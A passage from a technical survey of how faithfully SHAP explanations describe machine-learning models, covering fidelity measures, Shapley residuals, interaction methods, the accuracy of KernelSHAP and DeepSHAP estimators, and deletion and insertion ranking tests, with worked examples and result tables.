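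Rounded explanations are not guaranteed to be consistent, so a high consistency score for them is informative. How informative it is depends on the mix of predictions. Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult test data into a group where about 90% of people earned $50,000 or less and a group with nearly equal numbers of high and low earners. When 90% of the predictions in a group are the same, two people picked at random get the same prediction 82% of the time. In the nearly balanced group, chance agreement is close to 50%, and SHAP scored 0.885, the highest of the four methods compared. So on this dataset, even coarse SHAP values reveal a good deal about which side of the threshold a person falls on.

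They report no sufficiency score for SHAP. Calculating one would require a rule for deciding whether one applicant's contributions also apply to another, and SHAP doesn't include such a rule. This leaves SHAP's explanations incomplete, because a reader who sees "Income contributed +10" can't tell which other applicants the number holds for. By contrast, if the explanation is that a photograph contains zebras, anyone can check whether another photograph does too.

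### Fidelity near the explained input

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, built a testing tool called LEAF that supplies such a rule. It turns the contributions into a linear formula that takes any input, with the weight

wᵢ = φᵢ / (xᵢ − μᵢ)

for feature i, where xᵢ is the feature's actual value and μᵢ its value in the background. If an income 10,000 above the background contributes 5 points, LEAF assumes that each further 1,000 adds half a point.

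LEAF then scores how closely the formula matches the model at the explained input and around it. Local concordance is 1 minus the gap between their outputs at the explained input. LEAF computes it using only the K largest contributions, since people rarely want to read them all. Local fidelity is an F1 score that compares the formula's classifications with the model's on random inputs around the explained one. It is 1 when all the classifications match.

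In the main worked example, a random forest predicts from ten personality traits and other attributes whether a person often consumes caffeine. For one person, the model outputs 0.72. SHAP's four largest contributions plus the base value give 0.67, which is close to that output, so concordance is 0.949. Fidelity in the neighbourhood is only 0.375, against 0.762 for LIME, so SHAP's explanation is poor for people who resemble this person.

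LEAF's neighbourhood gives LIME an advantage, because Amparore and colleagues generate the random inputs the way LIME does, and LIME fits its formula to such inputs. They acknowledge this bias and that some of the inputs may be unrealistic. The noise added to each feature is scaled to that feature's spread in the training data, so some of the neighbours are quite far from the input being explained.

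Another defense of SHAP is that the linear formula comes from LEAF, which draws a straight line from the background value through the actual one. For the earlier one-feature model, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², with a background value of 0, the line passes through the outputs 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1. It predicts 3 at x = 2, where the model returns 1. SHAP's definition does not guarantee that the line matches the model there. Still, anyone who uses a feature's contribution to predict the effect of changing that feature extends the line in the same way, so LEAF measures the error in a common way of reading SHAP values.

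Prescriptivity, another LEAF measure, checks a single input farther from the one being explained. It uses the formula to find the nearest input on the boundary between two classes, then runs the model on that input. In a heart-risk example, the model gave a 49-year-old smoker a risk of 0.81. Changing three features according to the formula, including lowering systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, brought the model's output to about 0.49, very close to the target of 0.5. Amparore and colleagues chose this case because it worked well. SHAP also had better prescriptivity than LIME in the caffeine example, although its fidelity was lower. This suggests that a formula can locate the boundary in one direction and still misclassify many of the points around the input.

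The pattern held for 100 people from the caffeine data and six types of model. Only linear and logistic models gave high fidelity for both methods, and random forests did so for LIME alone. For neural networks and support vector machines, fidelity was very poor with both methods. Keeping more features hardly improved fidelity, so most of the error did not come from dropping small contributions. These results date from 2021 and cover a single dataset and small models (the standard neural network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons). They agree with the arithmetic of the sickness score, in that an additive explanation works where the model is nearly additive.

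### Shapley residuals

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) provides a measure of how much each contribution leaves out, which a user could use to judge how far to trust it. The same group published the critique based on products of features a year earlier.

Their method treats the coalitions as the corners of a cube with one dimension per feature. An edge joins two coalitions that differ by one feature, and each edge carries the change in v when that feature joins. The residual of a feature takes four steps:

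1. Keep the changes on the edges where this feature joins, and set all others to 0.
2. Look for a value function on the same cube whose changes match these numbers.
3. If none matches exactly, take the one with the smallest total squared difference. Its value for the full coalition, less its value for the empty one, is the feature's Shapley value.
4. The differences that remain, one for each edge, are the Shapley residual.

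For fever in the sickness score, the closest value function is 0 with no symptoms, 3 with fever, 2 with cough and 1 with both. The final 1 is fever's Shapley value, and the residual follows:

| Edge | Change kept for fever | Change in the closest function | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever joins nothing | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Fever joins cough | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Cough joins nothing | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Cough joins fever | 0 | −2 | 2 |

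The length of this vector, √(4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 4, measures how far fever's effect is from being fixed. If fever always added the same amount, every entry would be 0. Kumar and colleagues prove the converse, so a residual of 0 means that the contribution applies in every coalition.

Residuals can distinguish models that have the same SHAP explanation. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ both return 3 for the input (1, 1, 1). If the features are independent and average 0, each feature contributes 1 in both models. Over the eight coalitions, this explanation fits the first model perfectly but fits the second with an R² of 0.5. In the second model, the residual of x₁ is 0, while those of x₂ and x₃ are not. The joint residual of x₂ and x₃ is 0, which shows that they interact only with each other.

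The paper also gives an example from real measurements, in which a small decision tree uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office is occupied. For one reading, with a light level of 320 at hour 10, the expected probability is 0.24 when neither feature is known, 0.40 when only the light is known, 0.25 when only the hour is known, and 0.01 when both are. Light therefore raises the probability by 0.16 if it is revealed first and lowers it by 0.24 if it is revealed second, so its contribution is the average, −0.04. A reader would probably conclude that light hardly matters. The additive explanation has an R² of about 0 over the four coalitions, and the large residual for light is a sign of the problem.

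With conditional removal, the residual also reflects relationships in the data. Suppose the model is x₁ + 3x₂ and the features each have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation α. At the input (1, 1), the contributions are 1 + α and 3 − α, and each residual has length 2α. Because the model is linear, SHAP with interventional removal would reproduce it exactly, but conditional removal introduces an error into the additive explanation whenever the features are correlated.

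To calculate residuals, Kumar and colleagues compute v for every coalition, which restricts the method to about 20 to 30 features, with up to a billion numbers per residual. They also caution that people may misread residuals, as people misread Shapley values, and call for studies with users. A large residual is a reason to distrust a contribution, but it doesn't provide a better number.

### Adding interactions to the explanation

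The natural fix is to add the missing terms to the explanation. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) keeps KernelSHAP's regression, with its weights and two constraints, but gives a term to every group of up to ℓ features. The explanation's prediction for a coalition is then the sum of the terms for all groups inside it. With ℓ = 1, this is ordinary SHAP. With ℓ = 2, each pair of features also gets a term, and the terms for the sickness score are the 5, 5 and −8 that fit it exactly.

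Several sets of interaction values satisfy Shapley's axioms of linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency when these are extended to groups, so the axioms alone do not determine the terms. Earlier proposals added a further axiom. The Shapley-Taylor index, for example, sets each single-feature term (when ℓ is at least 2) to the feature's effect when added to the empty coalition and assigns the rest to larger groups. Tsai and colleagues instead require the terms to solve a weighted regression on v. They prove that only one set of values then satisfies the extended axioms, and that its regression uses the same weights as KernelSHAP.

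They illustrate the difference with 11 people who can work on a task. One person alone earns nothing. A larger group earns 1 per member, minus a penalty for each pair, since any two people may fail to cooperate. With a penalty of 0.2 per pair, all 11 together earn 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. Everyone is interchangeable, so everyone's Shapley value is 0, and SHAP predicts that no group earns anything:

| Group size | Earnings | SHAP | Faith-Shap with pairs |
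|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.72 |
| 5 or 6 | 3 | 0 | 2.86 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over all 2,048 possible groups, SHAP's R² is −46.6. An additive formula without constraints would predict between 2.7 and 2.8 for every group and reach an R² of about 0.001, so additivity alone loses nearly all the variation in earnings. The constraints lower R² much further by forcing the explanation to match the two groups that earn least. Adding terms for pairs while keeping the constraints raises R² to 0.87. Shapley-Taylor also allows pairs, but it doesn't choose their values to fit the model. All its terms are 0 here, so it predicts no better than SHAP.

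Pairs suit this constructed game because its penalties apply to pairs. A model that depends on combinations of three or more features needs larger groups. An explanation that includes groups of every size fits any value function exactly, but it then has one number for each coalition. For ten features, SHAP gives 11 numbers (including the base value), Faith-Shap with pairs gives 56, and an exact fit can take 1,024. This is an example of the trade-off between completeness and interpretability that Gilpin and colleagues describe.

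The number of possible groups also makes the terms hard to estimate, so methods such as SHAP-IQ work from a sample of coalitions. *SPEX* (2025) extends interaction explanations to large language models, where the features are pieces of a text and removing one means masking it. It evaluates an explanation by drawing 10,000 random masks for each text, running the model on the masked versions, and computing R² between the model's outputs and the explanation's predictions. This is the same R² as for the sickness score, estimated from a sample. It tests the explanation on coalitions that local accuracy does not cover, which the 2026 fidelity formula of Nanduri and colleagues does not do.

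The choice of masks affects which method scores higher. If a text has 100 words and every mask is equally likely, nearly all masks keep between 35 and 65 of the words. The score then mostly measures how well the explanation matches the model on text with about half its words missing. The masks almost never include the complete text, where SHAP has to match the model's output. Tsai and colleagues note that a regression that weights all masks equally yields Banzhaf values instead of SHAP values. Among additive explanations, Banzhaf values with a freely chosen base value therefore have the best expected R² on such masks, and SHAP can at most equal them. A low SHAP score on this test combines the error from additivity with the error from SHAP's constraints, and comparing SHAP with the Banzhaf fit on the same masks would separate the two.

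*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) evaluates these properties separately. It trains a surrogate to predict the original model's output for any coalition, then computes Shapley values and pairwise interactions from the surrogate without running the original again. It reports the surrogate's R², how close the Shapley values and interactions are to exact ones where those can be computed, and the gap between the sum of the contributions and the total they should equal. In one comparison, a surrogate built around the known graph of connections between features had both a higher R² and more accurate Shapley values than surrogates of similar size built without it. A high R² here shows that the surrogate, which can represent interactions, predicts the original model well. The Shapley values computed from it are still additive, and for a model like the sickness score they would predict the other coalitions as badly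 as before.

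## Whether KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP reach the exact Shapley values

The numbers in a SHAP plot are usually estimates, so they can misdescribe a model even where exact Shapley values would describe it well. To check for this, a researcher fixes a value function, computes the exact Shapley values from the model's outputs, and compares the estimates with them. This is a case of what Gilpin and colleagues call completeness on a substitute task. KernelSHAP's error comes from random sampling and shrinks with more model runs, while DeepSHAP's comes from a shortcut in the calculation, which extra computing does not remove.

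### Why KernelSHAP has to sample

Many datasets have far too many features for KernelSHAP to evaluate every coalition. The NHANES health survey, which researchers often use to test estimators, has 79 features and therefore about 6 × 10²³ coalitions. Evaluating each coalition takes one model run for every row of background data.

KernelSHAP therefore fits its regression to a random sample of coalitions, drawn with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel. Since the kernel already determines how often each coalition is drawn, the regression gives every draw equal weight.

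The sickness score shows how an uneven sample distorts the result. Take the patient with both symptoms, and let removing a symptom mean that the patient does not have it. Apart from the empty and full coalitions, KernelSHAP can draw only "fever alone" and "cough alone", which both score 5:

| Coalitions in the sample | Fever | Cough | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only fever alone | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| Fever alone three times, cough alone once | 3 | −1 | 2 |
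| Both equally often | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only the last row matches the exact values. But KernelSHAP constrains all three rows to add up to the patient's score, so checking the sum cannot detect a bad sample.

### Bias and variance

Covert and Lee studied the size of this sampling error. They proved that KernelSHAP is consistent if v is bounded, meaning that its estimates approach the exact Shapley values as the sample grows. They could not prove that it is unbiased, which would mean that its errors average out to zero over many runs, because the regression multiplies two quantities estimated from the same sample, and the average of such a product is hard to work out.

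They therefore measured the bias by running KernelSHAP 250 times at each sample size for one prediction of a census income model. They split the squared error into bias, the part that remains after averaging all the runs, and variance, the part that differs from run to run. Nearly all of the error was variance. They estimated the true values with very long sampling runs instead of computing them from all the coalitions, but this is a small weakness because KernelSHAP is consistent.

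Covert and Lee also built a provably unbiased version of KernelSHAP, which performed much worse. KernelSHAP uses its sample to estimate how often each feature and each pair of features appears in a coalition, while the unbiased version uses the known long-run frequencies. For example, suppose fever and cough add 5 points each, and the sample again contains fever three times and cough once. KernelSHAP returns 5 and 5, because an additive formula fits these data perfectly however often each coalition appears. The unbiased version returns 7.5 and 2.5, because it doesn't correct for fever appearing more often than cough in the sample.

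A cheaper improvement is paired sampling. Whenever the estimator draws a coalition, it also evaluates the complement, which contains exactly the features that the coalition leaves out. The table gives the number of samples each version needed to reach the same accuracy, relative to the best one:

| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
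| KernelSHAP | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Unbiased version, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Unbiased version | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |

On average, pairing reduced the number of samples KernelSHAP needed by a factor of nine. In the sickness example, it removes the error entirely because every draw of fever is paired with a draw of cough. Mayer and Wüthrich prove in *Shapley Values* (2025) that pairing also removes the error for any value function whose interactions involve at most two features, once the sample is large enough to determine the regression. Pairing is not guaranteed to help every estimator. *Adalina* (2026) derives a condition that predicts when pairing reduces the error of the paper's own sampling method.

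### How many coalitions are enough

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, measured the error at different sample sizes. They used ensembles of decision trees, for which TreeSHAP's interventional mode computes exact values quickly, and made 100 estimates at each sample size. The table adds their figures for bias and variance to give the mean squared error:

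| Dataset | Features | Version of KernelSHAP | 1,000 coalitions | 10,000 coalitions | 100,000 coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 10 | Standard | 7.5 | 0.79 | 0.082 |
| Diabetes | 10 | Paired | 6.5 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| NHANES | 79 | Standard | 0.19 | 0.017 | 0.0017 |
| NHANES | 79 | Paired | 0.025 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |
| Blog comments | 280 | Standard | 144,000 | 10,700 | 1,040 |
| Blog comments | 280 | Paired | 14,900 | 831 | 77 |

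The models' outputs are on different scales, so errors are comparable only within a dataset. Sampling ten times as many coalitions cuts the squared error roughly tenfold and the typical error, its square root, about threefold. Covert and Lee had proved this rate for their unbiased version of KernelSHAP and observed it for the original.

Sampling is wasteful for the diabetes dataset, which has ten features and so only 1,024 coalitions. Evaluating each coalition once would take about as much computation as the estimates in the 1,000-coalition column and would leave no error. The estimators in this comparison can draw the same coalition repeatedly, and they still have some error after 100,000 draws.

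Estimates can be very inaccurate when too few coalitions are sampled. On the blog data, the paired version had a squared error of about 547 million with 500 coalitions, compared with 14,900 with 1,000. This is probably because a coalition and its complement constrain the same combination of contributions once the total is fixed, so the 250 pairs give too few equations for 280 unknowns.

On the blog data, KernelSHAP was also less accurate than an adaptive variant of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method. The method samples each feature separately, and the variant takes more samples for features whose effect varies a lot between coalitions. At 100,000 coalitions, the variant's squared error was 59, against 77 for paired KernelSHAP. Chen and colleagues suspected that many of the 280 features hardly matter, so sampling all features equally wastes samples on them. To test this, they added 100 features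 with no effect to the diabetes data. This slowed every method, but affected the adaptive ones least.

Covert and Lee offer a stopping rule for when there are no exact Shapley values to compare with, as is usual for neural networks. As KernelSHAP samples coalitions, it also computes separate estimates from small batches and uses their spread to estimate the uncertainty of the overall result. Sampling stops when the largest standard deviation among the contributions falls below a chosen share, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest contribution. If the contributions range from −5 to 15, the 1% limit is 0.2. If the largest standard deviation after 1,000 coalitions is 0.6, it has to fall by a factor of three, which takes nine times the sample, or about 9,000 coalitions.

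An explanation that passes this rule can still rank features incorrectly. Two features with contributions of 3.1 and 3.0 could easily swap places when the standard deviation is 0.2. Chen and colleagues therefore propose sampling until more samples are very unlikely to change the order. A stable order matters most when it is all the user sees, as in a letter listing the main reasons for rejecting a loan.

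With few features, KernelSHAP can easily get their order right. *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide the value of a decision among eight groups of features, which have 256 coalitions. With a budget of 128, KernelSHAP identified the most important group for all 50 random seeds. Its average Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings that is 1 when they are identical, was 0.946, which means that on average it ordered less than one of the 28 pairs of groups wrongly.

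### Newer estimators

The Shapley kernel is a natural choice for weighting the regression, but it is not the best way to choose a sample. With 79 features, KernelSHAP draws coalitions of size 1 twenty times as often as coalitions of size 39. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replace these probabilities with leverage scores, which measure how much influence each data point has on a regression. Computing them normally requires going through every data point, in this case every coalition, but they prove that a coalition of size s has a leverage score of 1 / C(M, s). Each size therefore has the same total probability, so the estimator can pick a size at random and then a random coalition of that size. It adjusts the regression weights so that the solution still approaches the Shapley values.

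Musco and Witter compared their method, Leverage SHAP, with a basic KernelSHAP and the optimised version in the SHAP software. The software's version uses pairing and, when the budget allows, evaluates every coalition of a given size instead of sampling. The table shows the typical error relative to the size of the exact contributions, with a budget of ten coalitions per feature. The percentages are the square roots of the mean squared errors that Musco and Witter report.

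| Dataset | Basic KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in the SHAP software | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 17% | 5% | 2% |
| Adult income | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| NHANES | 23% | 8% | 7% |
| Communities and crime | 34% | 15% | 12% |

Leverage SHAP halved the squared error of the software's version of KernelSHAP, averaged over eight datasets. The improvement from the basic version to the software's was larger, so a study that reports only "KernelSHAP" should also be read as omitting which version it used, a detail that affects accuracy. On a dataset with four features, only 16 coalitions exist, fewer than the 40 that ten per feature would give. The software's version was then exact up to rounding, while the basic version still made errors.

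Musco and Witter also prove that the squared error of the contributions is at most εγ times their squared size, where ε shrinks as the sample grows and γ measures how badly the best additive explanation fits the model's outputs for the coalitions. In their experiments, all the regression-based estimators became less accurate as γ increased. Estimates therefore tend to be worst for models with strong interactions, where even the exact Shapley values predict the outputs for coalitions poorly.

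*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) has since derived how many sampled coalitions are enough to make the hard-to-analyse part of the error small. The number is on the order of M log⁴ M for KernelSHAP and M log² M for Leverage SHAP, and the two formulas differ by a factor of about 21 for M = 100 features. Both are upper limits with unspecified constants, however, and the measured difference between the methods is much smaller.

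Other recent estimators fit a more flexible formula than an additive one to the sampled coalitions. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to the regression, then divides each term equally among the features involved. The output is still one number per feature, and the interactions serve only to reduce the sampling error. *PolySHAP* reports more accurate estimates than KernelSHAP, but the number of terms grows quickly. For 101 features, there are 166,650 possible three-way interactions.

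Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, use decision trees to find the interactions that matter and include only those in the regression. They call the method OddSHAP and compare it with ten others, including RegressionMSR, which computes Shapley values from a tree model of the coalitions and then corrects for what the trees missed. Their tests include DistilBERT, a small language model, and a vision transformer, a type of image classifier. The table shows the mean squared error with about 100 coalitions per feature:

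| Estimator | DistilBERT (14 features) | Vision transformer (16 features) | Crime data (101 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling random orders | 0.00062 | 0.00012 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000035 | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000031 | 0.000010 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.000013 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over eight tasks, although RegressionMSR did slightly better on the two transformers. The comparison did not include plain KernelSHAP, but it did include the closely related Leverage SHAP. On the transformers, Leverage SHAP's squared error was two to four times that of the best method in the table, so this family of estimators does not seem to fail on newer architectures, at least when there are few features.

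RegressionMSR needs its correction because a substitute model fitted to the coalitions may be unable to represent v. Without a correction, the substitute's Shapley values may converge to the wrong answer, however many coalitions are used. On DistilBERT, the tree model without a correction had about twelve times the squared error of RegressionMSR.

### How DeepSHAP passes contributions backwards

DeepSHAP avoids sampling coalitions. It treats a neural network as a chain of simple components, computes Shapley values for each component separately, and combines them. Lundberg and Lee took the method of combining them from DeepLIFT. It uses multipliers, which express a contribution per unit of change from a reference value. For inputs xᵢ, intermediate values hⱼ and the final output f, with reference values marked by a star, the calculation runs as follows:

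1. For each intermediate value, compute its contribution to the output and divide by its change: m(hⱼ, f) = φⱼ(f) / (hⱼ − hⱼ*).
2. Do the same for the effect of each input on each intermediate value: m(xᵢ, hⱼ) = φᵢ(hⱼ) / (xᵢ − xᵢ*).
3. Multiply along each path from an input to the output and add up the paths: m(xᵢ, f) = Σ m(xᵢ, hⱼ) · m(hⱼ, f), where the sum runs over j. This is the chain rule from calculus, with multipliers in place of slopes.
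4. Multiply by the change in the input: φᵢ(f) ≈ m(xᵢ, f) · (xᵢ − xᵢ*).

DeepSHAP repeats the third step for networks with more layers. It is fast because Shapley values are easy to compute for linear components, for max pooling (which outputs the largest of several values) and for any function with a single input. Lundberg and Lee label the last step a "linear approximation".

A network with two inputs is enough to show the error. Let f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). ReLU, a common network component, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. We explain the input (1, 1) against the reference (0, 0). The intermediate value h = 2x₁ − x₂ is 1 for the input and 0 for the reference.

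1. The ReLU's output rises from 0 to 1 as h rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1.
2. The linear part has multipliers of 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.
3. Multiplying along the paths gives 2 · 1 = 2 and −1 · 1 = −1.
4. Both inputs changed by 1, so DeepSHAP's contributions are (2, −1).

For the exact values, we run the network on all four coalitions. Adding x₁ first raises the output by 2, and adding it second raises it by 1, so its Shapley value is 1.5. Adding x₂ first changes nothing, and adding it second lowers the output by 1, so its Shapley value is −0.5. The table shows what each explanation predicts for each coalition:

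| Features present | h | Model output | DeepSHAP predicts | Exact Shapley values predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| x₂ | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

DeepSHAP gives x₂ a contribution twice its exact Shapley value because it uses the ReLU's output only at h = 0 and h = 1, where the ReLU leaves h unchanged, and never at h = −1, where the ReLU changes it to 0. DeepSHAP's values are therefore the exact Shapley values for 2x₁ − x₂ without the ReLU. Over the four coalitions, the actual model's exact Shapley values predict its output with a total squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for DeepSHAP.

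The error can also hide features completely. If the model is instead ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂), with the same input and reference, h is −1 for the input. The ReLU then returns 0 for both, so its multiplier is 0 and DeepSHAP gives each feature 0. But x₁ on its own would produce an output of 2, which x₂ suppresses, so the exact Shapley values are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. In a fraud detector, DeepSHAP would not show that one feature was cancelling out evidence of fraud from the other.

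Checking that the contributions add up does not reveal either mistake. In the first model, (2, −1) and (1.5, −0.5) both sum to 1, and in the second, (0, 0) and (1, −1) both sum to 0. Rerunning DeepSHAP with the same background data does not reveal the mistakes either, because the calculation is not random and returns the same wrong numbers. KernelSHAP, by contrast, gives different values across runs when the sample is too small, so users at least have a sign that something is wrong.

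With several rows of background data, DeepSHAP explains the input against each row and averages the results. Interventional Shapley values are also averages over single references, but DeepSHAP's errors for different rows may not cancel. DeepSHAP is exact if the network behaves linearly over all the coalitions, for example because no ReLU switches on or off between them. This isn't guaranteed in a deep network with many features.

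### How large DeepSHAP's errors are

There is less evidence on real networks for DeepSHAP than for KernelSHAP. Chen and colleagues classify DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP as biased, but call DeepSHAP useful because it is so fast. They attribute the bias to the chain rule and to approximations within the layers. They also cite a study by Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in which a slower method called DASP came closer to the exact values than DeepLIFT did. DASP considers each coalition size separately and tracks how the average and spread of the network's internal values change from layer to layer. For d features, it needs up to about d² model runs. Chen and colleagues don't report the size of the gap between the methods, so readers can't use their survey to estimate how far off DeepSHAP's contributions are likely to be.

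The chain rule alone can cause errors. In Shapley Explanation Networks, each internal unit has only a few inputs, typically two to four, so finding exact Shapley values for every unit takes little computation. According to Chen and colleagues, the explanations are exact if the network has a single hidden layer but biased if it has more. The error in the ReLU example has the same cause, since the values for the linear part and for the ReLU were both exact and only their combination was wrong.

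In their experiment with a neural network and handwritten digits, Lundberg and Lee computed the SHAP values with KernelSHAP, using 50,000 samples, so the results provide little evidence about DeepSHAP. Fumagalli and colleagues' transformer results cover estimators that work on any model, and DeepSHAP is not one of the eleven estimators they tested.

Users can measure DeepSHAP's error on their own network. One way is to treat groups of pixels or words as single features and compute the exact Shapley values for the groups. With sixteen groups, this means evaluating 65,536 coalitions, which is feasible for many networks. But DeepSHAP's contributions for the pixels in a group do not generally add up to the group's exact value, so a large discrepancy may partly reflect the grouping. Running paired KernelSHAP on the individual features avoids this problem. The user runs it on a few dozen inputs,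 with the same background data and output as DeepSHAP, until its estimates settle. Any remaining difference between the two methods is then mostly DeepSHAP's error.

### What agreement with exact values proves

An estimator that passes this test computes Shapley values accurately, but those values may still not describe the model. Every objection to exact Shapley values also applies to a perfect estimate of them. For example, an accurate run of KernelSHAP still assigns 1/8 to the rejected bank customer's savings, although Huang and Marques-Silva count them as irrelevant.

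Fumagalli and colleagues give a precise account of what the exact values leave out. Any value function splits into an odd part and an even part:

v_odd(S) = [v(S) − v(Sᶜ)] / 2 and v_even(S) = [v(S) + v(Sᶜ)] / 2

where Sᶜ is the complement of S. The contributions depend only on the odd part. This explains why pairing works so well, because evaluating a coalition together with its complement lets the regression separate the two parts and discard the even one. For estimating Shapley values, the even part is noise. For describing the model, it may be most of what matters. In the sickness score, fever alone and cough alone are complements and both score 5, so their odd part is 0 and the 5 belongs entirely to the even part. We could change the score for a single symptom from 5 to 0 or to 500, and the exact contributions for a patient with both symptoms would still be 1 and 1.

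Researchers nevertheless use SHAP as the standard for grading other explanation methods. DFKI's catalogue of evaluation techniques describes Shapley values as a common reference and cites five papers, published between 2019 and 2024, that measure how similar other explanations are to SHAP's. This is reasonable for DeepSHAP and other methods designed to estimate Shapley values. For methods with a different purpose, the comparison is circular, because SHAP gets a perfect score by definition and a method that disagrees with it scores lower even when it describes the model accurately.

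Grading an explanation by its agreement with SHAP can mark a correct explanation as wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues' income models A and B respond to a raise in opposite ways, but both get a SHAP contribution of 10. The slope at the applicant's income correctly tells them apart, but grading it against SHAP would count its sign as wrong for model B. The catalogue cites a warning from Kumar and colleagues (2020) that checking one explanation method against another may only pass on biases they share. When the reference values are KernelSHAP estimates from a small sample, the grades also include the sampling error in those estimates.

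## Whether SHAP rankings match the model's measured responses

Many people use a SHAP plot only to see which features matter most. To test that ranking without assuming that Shapley values are the right answer, a researcher can change features in the order SHAP ranks them and record how the model's output changes. Gilpin and colleagues used this approach in their brute-force measurement of an image network, as did Lundberg and Lee when they masked digits. How the researcher removes features and scores the responses can determine whether SHAP does well.

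### Four scores and a worked example

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, collect ten scores of this kind. Two of them, deletion and insertion, use only the order of the features. With M features, and k running from 1 to M in both sums, they are:

Deletion = (1/M) Σ f(x without the top k features)

Insertion = (1/M) Σ f(x with only the top k features)

Plotting the outputs against k gives a deletion or insertion curve, and the score is the area under it. If the model relies on the top-ranked features, its output should fall quickly when they are removed and rise quickly when they are added back. A good ranking therefore has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

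Suppose a credit score gives 6 points to applicants who have both a steady job and a clean payment record, and another 4 points to those with savings. An applicant with all three scores 10. Let removing a feature mean that the applicant lacks it. The job and the record are worth nothing without each other, so each has an exact Shapley value of 3, and savings have 4. The table compares SHAP's order with another one:

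| Order of features | Deletion curve | Deletion score | Insertion curve | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings, job, record (SHAP) | 10, 6, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 0, 4, 4, 10 | 6.00 |
| Job, savings, record | 10, 4, 0, 0 | 1.33 | 0, 0, 4, 10 | 4.67 |

SHAP's ranking does poorly on the deletion test but well on the insertion test. Removing the job alone lowers the applicant's score by 6 points, but SHAP splits those points between the job and the record, so savings rank first. The deletion test starts from the complete applicant, where removing the job lowers the score most, while the insertion test starts from an applicant with none of these features, where only savings raise the score on their own. The Shapley values are exact, so neither result reveals an error in them.

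Two other scores use the sizes of the contributions as well. The researcher removes many different sets of features, written A, and compares the sum of their contributions with the drop in the output:

Faithfulness correlation = correlation between Σ φᵢ and f(x) − f(x without A)

Infidelity = average of [ Σ φᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x without A) ) ]²

Here Σ φᵢ runs over the features in A. Higher correlation and lower infidelity are better, but the correlation for the same explanation can change sign depending on how many features the test removes together. In the credit example, the correlation is 0.89 and the infidelity is 4.5 over all eight possible sets, including the empty one. If the test removes one feature at a time, the contributions are 3, 3 and 4, the drops are 6, 6 and 4, and the correlation is −1. If it removes two at a time, the summed contributions are 6, 7 and 7, the drops are 6, 10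 and 10, and the correlation is +1.

Infidelity is closely related to the test on the original model. Because SHAP's contributions add up to the output, the error for a removed set A equals the error of the additive explanation for the remaining features. When the test removes features the same way SHAP does, infidelity is the mean squared error of that explanation over the coalitions, so it measures how additive the model is and gives little information about the ranking that most users read.

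### KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP on eye scans

Hoping to reconcile the ten scores, Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation is the best on all ten if it correlates as well as possible with the output drops, whichever sets of features the test removes. The theorem assumes that such an explanation exists, but none does for the credit score, because different removals require opposite rankings of the record and savings. Removing the record alone lowers the score by 6 points and removing savings alone lowers it by 4, so the record would need the larger contribution. But removing the job and the record lowers it by 6, while removing the job and savings lowers it by 10, so savings would need the larger contribution.

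Their experiments include 12 tasks with images, text and tables. Three of them use retinal scans and explain three image classifiers: DeiT, which is a vision transformer, and EfficientNet and ResNet, which are convolutional networks. The results for KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP were:

| Model | Method | Deletion | Insertion | Faithfulness correlation | Mean rank among 15 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
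| DeiT | KernelSHAP | 0.314 | 0.888 | 0.018 | 4.2 |
| DeiT | DeepSHAP | 0.413 | 0.908 | 0.060 | 6.9 |
| EfficientNet | KernelSHAP | 0.303 | 0.403 | −0.031 | 10.9 |
| EfficientNet | DeepSHAP | 0.260 | 0.351 | 0.050 | 7.3 |
| ResNet | KernelSHAP | 0.343 | 0.734 | −0.029 | 12.1 |
| ResNet | DeepSHAP | 0.253 | 0.808 | 0.103 | 5.6 |

The mean rank is a method's average position across all ten scores, so lower is better. On DeiT, KernelSHAP has the best deletion score of all 15 methods but comes tenth on faithfulness correlation. Guo and colleagues also turn infidelity into a correlation, for which higher is better. On these scans, it lies between −0.03 and 0.04 for both SHAP methods.

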